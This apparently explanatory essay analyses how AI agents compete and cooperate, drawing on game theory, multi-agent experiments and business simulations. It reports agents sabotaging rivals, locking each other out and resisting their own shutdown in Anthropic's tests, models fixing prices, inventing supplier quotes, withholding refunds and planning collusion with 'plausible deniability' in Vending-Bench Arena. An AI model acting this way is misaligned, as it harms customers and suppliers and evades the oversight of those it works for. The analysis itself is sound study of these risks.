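Leaders may help even without the power to enforce anything. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested this in another version of GovSim. In each round, candidates proposed a policy and the other agents voted, but each agent still chose its own catch in private. Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%.

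Some of the improvement may have come from adding agents instructed to care about the group, rather than from the elections themselves. The candidates' prompts gave them attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive, while the voters' prompts were neutral. The voters most often elected candidates prompted to maximise the group's total, and these leaders also fished.

Sanctions are another common remedy. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested them in a public-goods game, in which agents contribute to a common pool instead of taking from one. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. An agent that contributes one token gets back 0.23, while the other six gain 1.37 between them, so contributing benefits the group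 but leaves the contributor with less.

Each round, the agents also chose whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to take three from another member or to give it one. Full cooperation would earn each agent 52 tokens a round, and universal free-riding would earn it 40. These are some of the results:

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 or less | Choices to join the group with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
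|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

In the table, the four models without extended reasoning never free-rode, but several of the reasoning models did, though not all. Besides o1-mini, the free-riders included o1-preview, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 51% of its decisions, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of it.

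No prompt told the agents to maximise their own earnings, but in one explanation o1-mini assumed that goal and reasoned that contributing nothing would achieve it. Because all seven copies played in much the same way, they earned slightly less than if none had ever contributed or used sanctions.

This experiment compares models, so it is weak evidence of how well sanctions work. Models that more often joined the group with sanctions generally earned more, but perhaps only because cooperative models were more likely to join it. Most models also used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in a similar experiment mainly punished. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment makes the two agents lose four tokens in total, so punishment has to prevent a lot of free-riding to make up for that loss.

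The agents in the server experiment needed to make different choices to avoid crowding, and neither sanctions nor kinder objectives would have solved that problem. Ezaki and colleagues tried a rule that used each agent's random number to assign it to a server. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose freely. This raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the agents free to choose also went to B.

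## When obstructing a rival pays better than producing

An agent that overfishes a shared lake harms the others as a side effect of getting its own catch. When rank decides who wins, an agent may act solely to harm a rival, because it can move up either by doing better or by making the rival do worse.

Economists have analyzed this problem in firms that promote or pay workers by comparing them. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that if workers are indifferent to risk, paying them by rank can lead to the same efficient effort as paying them for their output. But workers in that model chose only how hard to work. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) considered workers who could also sabotage one another, defining sabotage as any costly action by one worker that reduces another's output. It found that firms that pay by comparison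 do better with a somewhat narrower gap between high and low pay when sabotage is possible.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) distinguishes sabotage from mere nastiness by the saboteur's expectation of gain. In one of its examples, a cash register company in the 1890s employed special salesmen to follow its rivals' salesmen from shop to shop. Their job was to talk customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed, not to sell anything.

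### A contest with two ways to get ahead

Suppose two agents compete, and each extra unit of lead is worth 1 to an agent. Effort of *a* costs *a*²/2 and adds *a* to the agent's own output. Sabotage of *b* costs *b*² and removes *b* from the rival's output. Each agent's payoff is then

own net output − rival's net output − *a*²/2 − *b*²

One more unit of effort or sabotage raises the lead by 1. The penalty for an extra unit of effort is about *a*, so the agent increases effort until *a* = 1. The penalty for an extra unit of sabotage is about 2*b*, so the agent stops at *b* = 0.5. Neither choice depends on what the rival does.

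| | Net output per agent | Cost per agent | Net output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sabotage possible | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The deduction from an agent's payoff is twice as large for sabotage (*b*) as for the same amount of effort (*a*), but the agents still use sabotage. For an agent already working hard, more effort adds nearly 1 to the deduction per unit of lead gained, while the first bit of sabotage adds almost nothing. Sabotage widens the lead with a smaller added deduction than effort as long as *b* is less than half of *a*.

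The agents tie in both rows, so each spends an extra 0.25 on sabotage that gains it nothing. Both would be better off if they agreed not to sabotage each other, and better off still if they also agreed not to work, since they would then tie at zero output and spend nothing. The lost output hurts whoever would have received it, such as the firm that runs the contest, and the last column of the table counts that party as well as the two agents.

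Lazear's remedy is to make the lead less valuable. If a unit of lead is worth *v* instead of 1, the agents choose *a* = *v* and *b* = *v*/2. Their net output falls to *v*/2, but their costs fall faster, to 3*v*²/4. Output minus cost is highest when *v* is 1/3, at about 0.08 per agent. That is better than the −0.25 when *v* is 1, but far below the 0.50 that the agents would reach if they couldn't sabotage each other, because the smaller prize also discourages work. An organiser can also discourage sabotage directly, for instance by punishing it.

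An organiser that can measure output could drop the contest and pay each agent 1 per unit of its own output. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would then choose an effort of 1 and no sabotage, but an agent with a rivalry weight of λ would still choose sabotage of λ/2. People seem to have some of this rivalry. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which people sabotaged others when they could see their own rank, even though they earned a fixed wage.

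When an agent has many rivals, hurting one of them does little for its relative payoff, as explained in the section on rivalry. But if only first place wins a prize, the strongest contestant becomes a target. When one rival is certain to beat all the others, an agent can improve its chances only by doing better itself or by weakening that rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler report experiments with three contestants in which players who led going into the final round were sabotaged more, and players worked less hard early on because they expected this. To avoid sabotage, the strongest contestants might not enter at all.

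Outside the laboratory, saboteurs rarely leave records, so much of the evidence comes from sport. When the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. The fouls are better evidence of sabotage than the extra defenders, since defending is an ordinary part of football, though Chowdhury and Gürtler do count the extra defenders as evidence.

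Sabotage isn't always bad for the wider group. If two firms lobby for the same contract, their lobbying is a waste, and the fear of sabotage may lead both to spend less on it.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Agents can learn to obstruct each other even when nobody rewards them for their rank. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained pairs of RL agents to play two simple video games. Each agent learned to maximise its own reward, which corresponds to a rivalry weight of 0.

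In the first game, Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and each apple grows back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits put the other player out of the game for a while. The shooter gets no points for this, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself.

Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after being hit. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured how often each one fired while both were in play. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

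Scarcity can make it worthwhile to remove a rival. Suppose one agent can pick at most 50 apples in some period. If only 20 grow, two agents that share them equally get 10 each, but an agent that removes its rival by shooting it can get all 20. If 100 grow, each agent can pick 50 whether or not the other is there, so shooting would only waste time. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, even the agents most inclined to shoot didn't learn to do so when apples were very plentiful.

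In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to later rewards shot more, because shooting takes time now and brings more apples later. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such patience instead helps to sustain cooperation. The agents also treated each other as part of the environment and didn't reason about how the other was learning, so a threat of retaliation couldn't deter them as it deters a player who thinks ahead.

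In *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), agents with larger neural networks also shot more, however scarce the apples were. But in the second game, Wolfpack, agents with larger networks cooperated more. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one touches it, every wolf close enough gets a reward. A catch is worth more when both wolves are nearby.

Leibo and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but shooting the rival requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler. To hunt together, the wolves have to find each other first, or one has to find the prey and wait for its partner. The larger networks were better at learning the more difficult behaviour, which was aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

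This explanation fits both games, but it rests on a comparison of two network sizes, and the networks were tiny by current standards. A more direct test would make the beam easier to aim and check whether the small networks shot as often as the large ones. The experiments are better evidence about scarcity than about what more capable AI systems will do.

LLM agents can obstruct rivals without any such training, sometimes even when doing so doesn't benefit them. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) includes two records of Cleanup, another game about collecting apples, in which two allied agents repeatedly zapped the other players. In one, the allies stood next to apples but kept zapping instead of picking the apples. The records are illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common this is, and the agents were responding to a prompt about collusion.

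### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In a test by Anthropic, three Claude agents rewrote the same software in different programming languages. Only one version could end up running on the shared server, so the agents were in effect competing, and they sabotaged one another. Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic classified the runs by how the conflict ended:

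- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one refused to take any further part
- by truce, when all three agreed to a resolution, such as standing down
- not at all.

Most conflicts between copies of Mythos 5, Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8 ended within two hours, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved.

Mythos 5's 98% truce rate could make its agents look more peaceful than they were, because it counts only how the runs ended. Agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and in some runs the winner then gave up its victory and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a model that is better at carrying out tasks isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner.

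Some conflicts ended once the agents realised that the others were following instructions rather than obstructing them on purpose. In many of these runs, the agents apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

Clearing up the misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, though. The three tasks remained incompatible after the agents understood them, so an agent that cared only about finishing its own would still have had reason to fight. Agents that agreed to stop must have cared about something else, perhaps the damage they were doing or what the people in charge would want. The agents most willing to make peace may also have been the ones that chose to find out what the others wanted. Anthropic could test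 this by telling half the groups about the conflicting instructions at the start.

Instructions to compete can also make models more hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models arguing with one another became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when their prompt made the debate explicitly competitive. Without that prompt, they showed little competitive behaviour beyond some boasting. But Anthropic's agents fought without being told to compete, so removing competitive language from prompts wouldn't prevent this kind of conflict.

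Judging these outcomes also requires deciding whose welfare counts. If all three agents agree to a truce and stand down, they all fail at their tasks as written, but the owner of the software is probably still better off than after a fight that makes the server unusable. A quick victory by force gets one version finished, which might look efficient, but it lets the most forceful agent choose the language instead of the owner.

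### An accidental conflict over a shared directory

A similar conflict has happened by accident. Anthropic describes it in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models. Mythos 5 agents were supposed to solve mathematics problems, but a fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they had to share files, tools and a limit on requests. Many of the agents shut down the others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some mistakenly thought that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning.

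Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare. This one involved many agents, but it was the only instance Anthropic observed while monitoring most of its internal use of the model. Destructive behaviour in general also seems uncommon. To make trouble likely, Anthropic (2026) had models continue real coding sessions from just before a Claude model had done something destructive, yet it flagged only 1–2% of the new sessions. But these figures come from a period when agents mostly worked separately. Conflicts could become more common as more agents share files and servers, even if each agent is no more aggressive.

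The agents in both of Anthropic's cases were trying to complete assigned tasks, not to become rich or powerful. This fits the part of Omohundro's argument that says even an agent with a harmless goal can have a reason to act against whoever is in its way. The cases are much weaker evidence that such agents would go on to accumulate resources, since Anthropic doesn't describe any of them gathering more than its task required.

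The two conflicts also need different solutions. The mathematics agents could all have finished with separate directories and enough requests, much as the Gathering agents had no reason to shoot when there were plenty of apples. More resources wouldn't have helped the agents rewriting the software, because it could end up in only one language. Someone had to choose that language, and many of the agents that made peace asked a human to do it.

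## AI agents competing for profit in markets

Sellers can also end a price war by agreeing not to undercut one another. Their customers then usually pay more, whereas the truce among Anthropic's software agents probably benefited the software's owner.

### How sellers keep prices high

Economists often study price competition with the Bertrand game, in which sellers of identical goods each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest seller. Suppose each seller pays 10 for an item, and 60 customers will each pay up to 16 for one. If every seller charges 16, they share a profit of 360. But a seller that drops its price to 15.99 gets all the customers and earns almost all of the 360. Its rivals then have to cut their prices too, and the undercutting continues until the price is barely above 10.

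At a price of 16, the sellers gain 360 and the customers gain nothing, while at a price of 10 the customers gain the 360. All 60 customers buy at either price, so collusion here only moves money from customers to sellers.

Sellers that meet repeatedly can protect the high price with a threat. Suppose *n* sellers all charge 16, and if anyone undercuts, the others charge 10 forever. A seller that keeps to 16 earns 360/*n* in every round, while one that undercuts earns about 360 once and nothing afterwards. With δ again as the weight on the next round, keeping to 16 is worth (360/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total. This is at least 360 when

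δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

If δ is the chance of another round, the market has to last at least *n* rounds on average for *n* sellers to collude. Three sellers need to expect at least three rounds and eight sellers at least eight, because when there are more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and just as much to gain by undercutting.

Sellers can collude without talking to each other if each expects a price cut to start a price war. This makes such collusion hard to prosecute, since laws like the Sherman Act mainly target agreements between competitors.

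*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible price, given the prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then used the result to update the table.

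The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. Two sellers captured about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. Three sellers captured 64%, and four captured 56%.

To test whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds. The programs had therefore learned to punish undercutting. This learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, so a firm would probably have to train such a program in a simulation before using it in a real market.

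### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let agents based on large language models set prices. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. Prices were lower when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, but they were still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues found that the agents kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

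Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight agents in a Bertrand game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent warned the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

When Anthropic stopped the agents from communicating directly, they used a public price list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but identical prices aren't enough to prove it, because sellers that compete fiercely in a Bertrand game also end up charging the same price, just above cost. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, how many games it ran or how much customers lost. It could test for collusion by forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano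 and colleagues did, and seeing whether the others punished it.

### When the prompt explains how to cooperate

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that language models tend to cooperate when they play for several rounds and know that the game isn't zero-sum. They tested agents based on Gemini Pro in two games. In one, agents bid for a network's capacity, which is divided in proportion to their bids. This is the Tullock contest from the section on win conditions, with capacity as the prize.

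The agents' behaviour depended heavily on the prompt:

- When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they moved to the Nash equilibrium.
- When it told them to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their bids very slowly, and the result depended on their first, random moves.
- When it didn't mention the number of rounds, their play became unstable.
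- When it explained how to cooperate, they approached the highest combined payoff.

The last of these prompts included a "Key Insight for Collaboration": if everyone lowers their bids by the same factor, they all get the same capacity for less money. It also had instructions to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish exploitation with a high one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but weak evidence that they would come up with one on their own. Yao and colleagues also found that groups of agents didn't get close to the best combined payoff when they could see only the total of the bids.

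In one game, Agent 1 lowered its bid to 0.1 while Agent 2 lowered its bid to 0.2. If the whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent, the payoffs are as follows (the last column is what the network's operator collects):

| Bids | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

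Agent 1 treated the rise in its payoff from 0.50 to 0.57 as an improvement, even though Agent 2 was now getting twice as much. It decided to keep bidding 0.1 so that Agent 2 might match it. An agent with a rivalry weight λ above about 0.1 would have preferred the original tie. Agent 1 could also have earned 0.94 in the short term by bidding about 0.43 against Agent 2's 0.2.

Yao and colleagues conclude from the agents' reasoning that fairness is central to this cooperation. They model fairness as a weight on the other players' payoffs, which works like a negative λ. But this weight shrinks as the last round approaches and drops almost to zero as soon as an opponent stops cooperating. A purely selfish agent that cooperates only while it expects something in return would behave the same way.

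Every row of the table adds up to 2, so the agents' cooperation in this example creates no value and only takes money from the operator. In an auction, people would call this kind of cooperation bid-rigging.

The other game is a Cournot game, in which agents choose quantities. It has the same formula as the two-seller market in the section on relative payoffs, where full cooperation between the sellers would cost buyers more than the sellers would gain. Such a change still counts as an improvement under Yao and colleagues' measure of social welfare, because the measure includes only the players.

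### How Vending-Bench Arena works

Agents in these pricing games make one kind of decision, while agents in Vending-Bench Arena run a whole business, which gives them many more ways to compete or cheat.

The Arena is the multiplayer version of Vending-Bench 2. According to TechFeed, a model in the single-player version starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run. It must negotiate with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. A model's main single-player score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI.

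In the Arena, the models can also email one another, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AI systems, but all of them use human aliases, so they can't tell which model is which. They can report unfair behaviour to the management, though Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes the contest as having no effective outside enforcement.

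The benchmark's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives at the start, tells it to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", with the balance measured after a year. This goal is absolute payoff (λ = 0). The prompt doesn't tell the model to beat anyone or threaten to shut it down if it loses. But TechRepublic describes the Arena models' mission as making more money than the others, and Retail Systems mentions both maximising profit and winning the competition. These descriptions could reflect an extra instruction in the Arena or simply the fact that a contest ranks its players, so it is unclear whether the agents were also told to beat their rivals.

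An agent whose only goal is a high balance can benefit from a cartel, while one whose only goal is to finish ahead of its competitors has more reason to betray it. The phrase "whatever it takes" makes misconduct harder to interpret, because a model could treat it as permission to break ordinary business rules.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Claude Opus 4.6 set a single-player record with an average balance of $8,017.59. The previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged $5,478.16. Claude World reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a price-fixing cartel.

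Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented price quotes from other suppliers when negotiating and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 paid all of its refunds and cited real prices, yet still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. However, it also took part in some price cartels.

Opus 4.8 was more honest but less successful, losing to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Andon Labs found price-fixing but none of the deception it had seen in earlier models. In one case, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against agents that broke agreements. When it refused to do something unethical, its reason usually seemed to be the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often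 given ethical reasons.

In five Vending-Bench Arena runs against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could control the rival's prices. It finished behind both other models.

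In business simulations other than the Arena games, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a difference at least this large would appear about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels (by Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more opportunities to collude. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because a larger proportion of its emails were about coordination.

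In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. TechFeed gives the final balances, and TechRepublic gives the number of truces that each model broke across all runs:

| | Final balance | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 broke the most truces in the Arena and came second. Some press reports make it look as if it won, because they give its result as $11,182, which is its average over five single-player runs, where it placed first.

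Sol won, but it did not always deal fairly either. In the episode Reece recounts, Sol undercut the $2.15 price floor it had itself proposed. Each drink cost the sellers $1.50, so three sellers sharing the market equally at $2.15 would each earn about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that charged $2.14 and attracted everyone would earn 64 cents per customer, nearly three times as much.

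### Did misconduct make the models richer?

The evidence that misconduct contributed to Opus 4.6's record score of $8,017.59 is weak. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* attributes the score partly to lying about a refund, trying to coordinate prices with competitors and deceiving suppliers. But this was a single-player score, and the cartel that Claude World describes was in the multiplayer Arena, so the cartel can't have contributed to it.

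Unpaid refunds can explain only part of Opus 4.6's record result. In its year-end review, the model estimated that avoiding refunds had saved it hundreds of dollars, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro by $2,539. Deceiving suppliers may have helped more. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after falsely claiming to buy exclusively from one supplier. We don't know how much of that discount it could have negotiated honestly.

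Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving people and earned less, but honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because the model also made mistakes that honesty didn't require. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supposed membership. It often left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower the price of a Coke even after sales had stopped. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Honesty might explain part of that difference, because Opus 4.7 sometimes invented competing quotes.

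Opus 4.8 also did better in single-player games when it reasoned less, with no obvious connection to honesty. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's limited memory, forcing it to summarise and discard information more often. Fable 5 returned to deception, but it made less profit than Opus 4.7 in single-player games at every level of reasoning effort.

Collusion may have helped Fable 5's rivals beat it. When two of three sellers agree to charge more, the third can undercut them and take most of the customers. If two machines charge $2.15 for a drink and a third charges $2.00, the third gets nearly every sale and makes 50 cents on each. GPT-5.5 could therefore have profited from cartels that it refused to join. If so, its success doesn't show that it would have done equally well in a market without collusion.

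In the July contest, refunds were too small to decide the result. TechRepublic reported refunds of $8.54 for Opus 5 and $655 for Sol, or about $1.40 and $109 a run if both figures cover six runs. If either model had matched the other's refunds, Sol's lead would have grown by about $108, which is small compared with its actual lead of about $400 in final balance.

The number of truces each agent broke doesn't explain the final ranking either. Sol broke far fewer than Opus 5 and finished ahead of it, but Kimi broke the fewest and came last by a wide margin. The count also doesn't measure how much each broken truce was worth, and breaking one at the right moment could earn more than breaking ten that hardly affected sales.

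The safest conclusion is that a model didn't need to be the most dishonest in the Arena to win. We can't tell from these comparisons whether misconduct raised or lowered a particular model's earnings, because the models also differed in negotiation, stocking and pricing. Finding out would require running the same model many times against the same rivals, with and without the ability to collude or withhold refunds. Each contest also had only five or six runs, too few to reliably rank models that finished close together.

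### Instructions about conduct

The Arena contests don't show whether telling an AI seller to obey the law and treat customers fairly is enough to make it do so, because they compare different models rather than the same model with different rules of conduct. The pricing experiments give some indirect evidence. Fish and colleagues got agents to lower prices by reminding them of the benefits of undercutting, and Yao and colleagues got agents to cooperate by explaining how. But both changes affected what the agents expected to be profitable, so neither shows that an agent would follow a rule that costs it money.

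Fable 5's behaviour suggests that knowing the rule may not be enough to stop an agent from breaking it. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a price agreement it could pass off as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids behaviour that is easy to detect rather than behaviour that does the most harm. In that case, a rule would work better if the company also checked the agent's emails and refunds.

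A good test would add an explicit ban on collusion and deception to the prompt and leave everything else unchanged. It would have to measure how often the agent broke the ban and how much money it made. A second version could remove the words "whatever it takes" to see whether they had encouraged the misconduct.

Ordinary safety tests may not predict how a model behaves under pressure to make money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model to date, based on an automated audit of its behaviour. This is consistent with the Arena results, because a model can improve on average across many situations and still behave badly when its only stated goal is money. Anthropic also found that when Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around restrictions in internal use, it was trying to complete a user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. Much of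 the misconduct in the Arena could also have come from models trying to complete the task they were given.

### Customers who aren't real

The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, so one could object, as with the strategy games, that they were only playing. This objection applies to some kinds of misconduct more than others. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that withholds refunds for this reason might pay real customers. But knowing that a market is simulated doesn't make a cartel more profitable, so agents that collude to raise their balance would have the same incentive in a real market.

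The final balances also don't measure how well the customers did. To measure that, Andon Labs would need to compare what customers paid with what the goods were worth to them, subtract the cost of faulty products, and count the people who left without buying. An honest seller could score badly. Opus 4.8 overpriced its drinks and often had little to sell, although in the Arena its customers could usually go to another machine.

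Even lying has mixed effects when we count everyone it affects. If an agent tricks a supplier into charging 40% less, the supplier loses money on every item it sells to that agent. If the agent faces strong competition from other sellers, it might pass much of the saving on to customers, but in a cartel it could keep the money.

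## Whether the most ruthless accumulators prevail in the long run

The vending contests stop after one simulated year. If a market runs much longer and its sellers can reinvest their earnings, small differences in how much they spend on other things can determine who ends up owning most of it.

Suppose A and B start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year. A reinvests everything. B spends a fifth of its income on something else it cares about, so its wealth grows by only 4%. After *t* years, A's share of their combined wealth is

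1.05ᵗ/(1.05ᵗ + 1.04ᵗ)

which is 72% after 100 years, 87% after 200 and 99% after 500. This argument is about which agents end up with the most, so it doesn't depend on whether most goals give an agent a reason to seek resources.

B still grows richer in absolute terms. After 100 years it has 50 times its original wealth and has spent another 12 times that original amount on what it cares about, while A has spent nothing. A has won only if winning means having the largest share. But shares matter when the two want something in fixed supply, such as land, because A can outbid B for it. How long the growth lasts also matters. If it stops after a century and both keep what they have, B still owns 28% of their combined wealth.

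### Which investors survive

Reinvesting everything isn't enough if an agent invests badly. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

| Share of wealth bet on heads each round | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round in a long game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin |

An agent that bets everything each round has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Its average wealth is still high because it would be 1,024 times as rich if it won every round. Betting 20% of its wealth each round gives the fastest typical growth. This is the bet chosen by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

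The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied the same problem in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), for a market where investors' own trades set the prices. They found that if all investors save the same share of their wealth, the fittest rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth with accurate beliefs. In a market where exactly one asset pays each period, this means dividing wealth among the assets in proportion to their chances of paying.

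Suppose one of two assets pays off each period, the first with a 60% chance and the second with a 40% chance. An accurate investor splits its wealth 60–40 between them, while a rival splits its wealth equally. The accurate investor's wealth, relative to its rival's, rises by 20% when the first asset pays and falls by 20% when the second does. Over many periods, it typically gains 2% a period on the rival. It could spend 1% of its wealth each period and still take over the market from a rival that spends nothing, but it would lose if it spent 3%.

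So neither the most frugal investor nor the boldest always prevails. But the result concerns the very long run. If 1,000 reckless agents each bet everything on their own coin, about six would survive ten rounds, and those six would own about four times as much as 1,000 agents following the Kelly rule. A few rounds later, probably none of them would have anything. The result also assumes that investors can't take one another's wealth by force or fraud.

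### How competition could erode other values

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied the selection argument to space colonization. He assumed that interstellar colonists have varied values, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems. Each system then goes to whoever arrives first. After enough time, the colonists at the frontier are those that sustain the highest average speed, because those that slow down for anything else fall behind.

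The race is wasteful because colonies at the frontier trade safety for speed until, on average, only one of the ships each launches survives to found a new colony. A colony that could launch a million ships would, on average, lose all but one.

Even so, the fastest colonists would take only the resources that support rapid growth. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Slower colonists could use what remains, though he largely left them out of his model. If they set out from the same place at 79% of the speed of the first wave, they would reach about half as much space. The fastest colonists would therefore win the race to arrive first, but they wouldn't necessarily hold the most resources.

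Selection also needs many generations, and *Space races* points out that colonists who travel very far between settlements would go through few, so competition might lead to different strategies. Selection also has little effect if the colonists agree to restrain themselves. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the mix of behaviour among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

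Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that agents differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more copies than others. AI systems could meet these conditions if developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that earn less. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems that deceive people and seek power, because companies that hold back will lose business.

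Selection favours whichever traits the selectors reward. Dogs evolved partly under human selection, and friendly dogs did well. If customers leave companies whose AI systems cheat them, selection will favour honest systems, though only as far as customers can detect the cheating.

Better information for customers can also make competition harsher. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) notes that when shoppers don't pay close attention to prices, companies have room to treat their workers well. If AI tools find every shopper the lowest price, companies may have to treat workers worse to save customers a few cents. But AI Impacts knows of no case in which this kind of competition threatened humanity's existence, and says AI could also reduce such competition, for example by showing rivals in an arms race who is ahead.

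In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system causes it. In one, automated companies trade mostly with one another and keep expanding to stay competitive. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Replacing one company with a kinder one wouldn't help much, because a competitor would take over its business.

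One objection is that a company loyal to its human shareholders could join the same network, produce just as efficiently and pay them the profits, which they could use to protect what they need. This would work only if agents with different values can compete in the same way.

### Copying the accumulator

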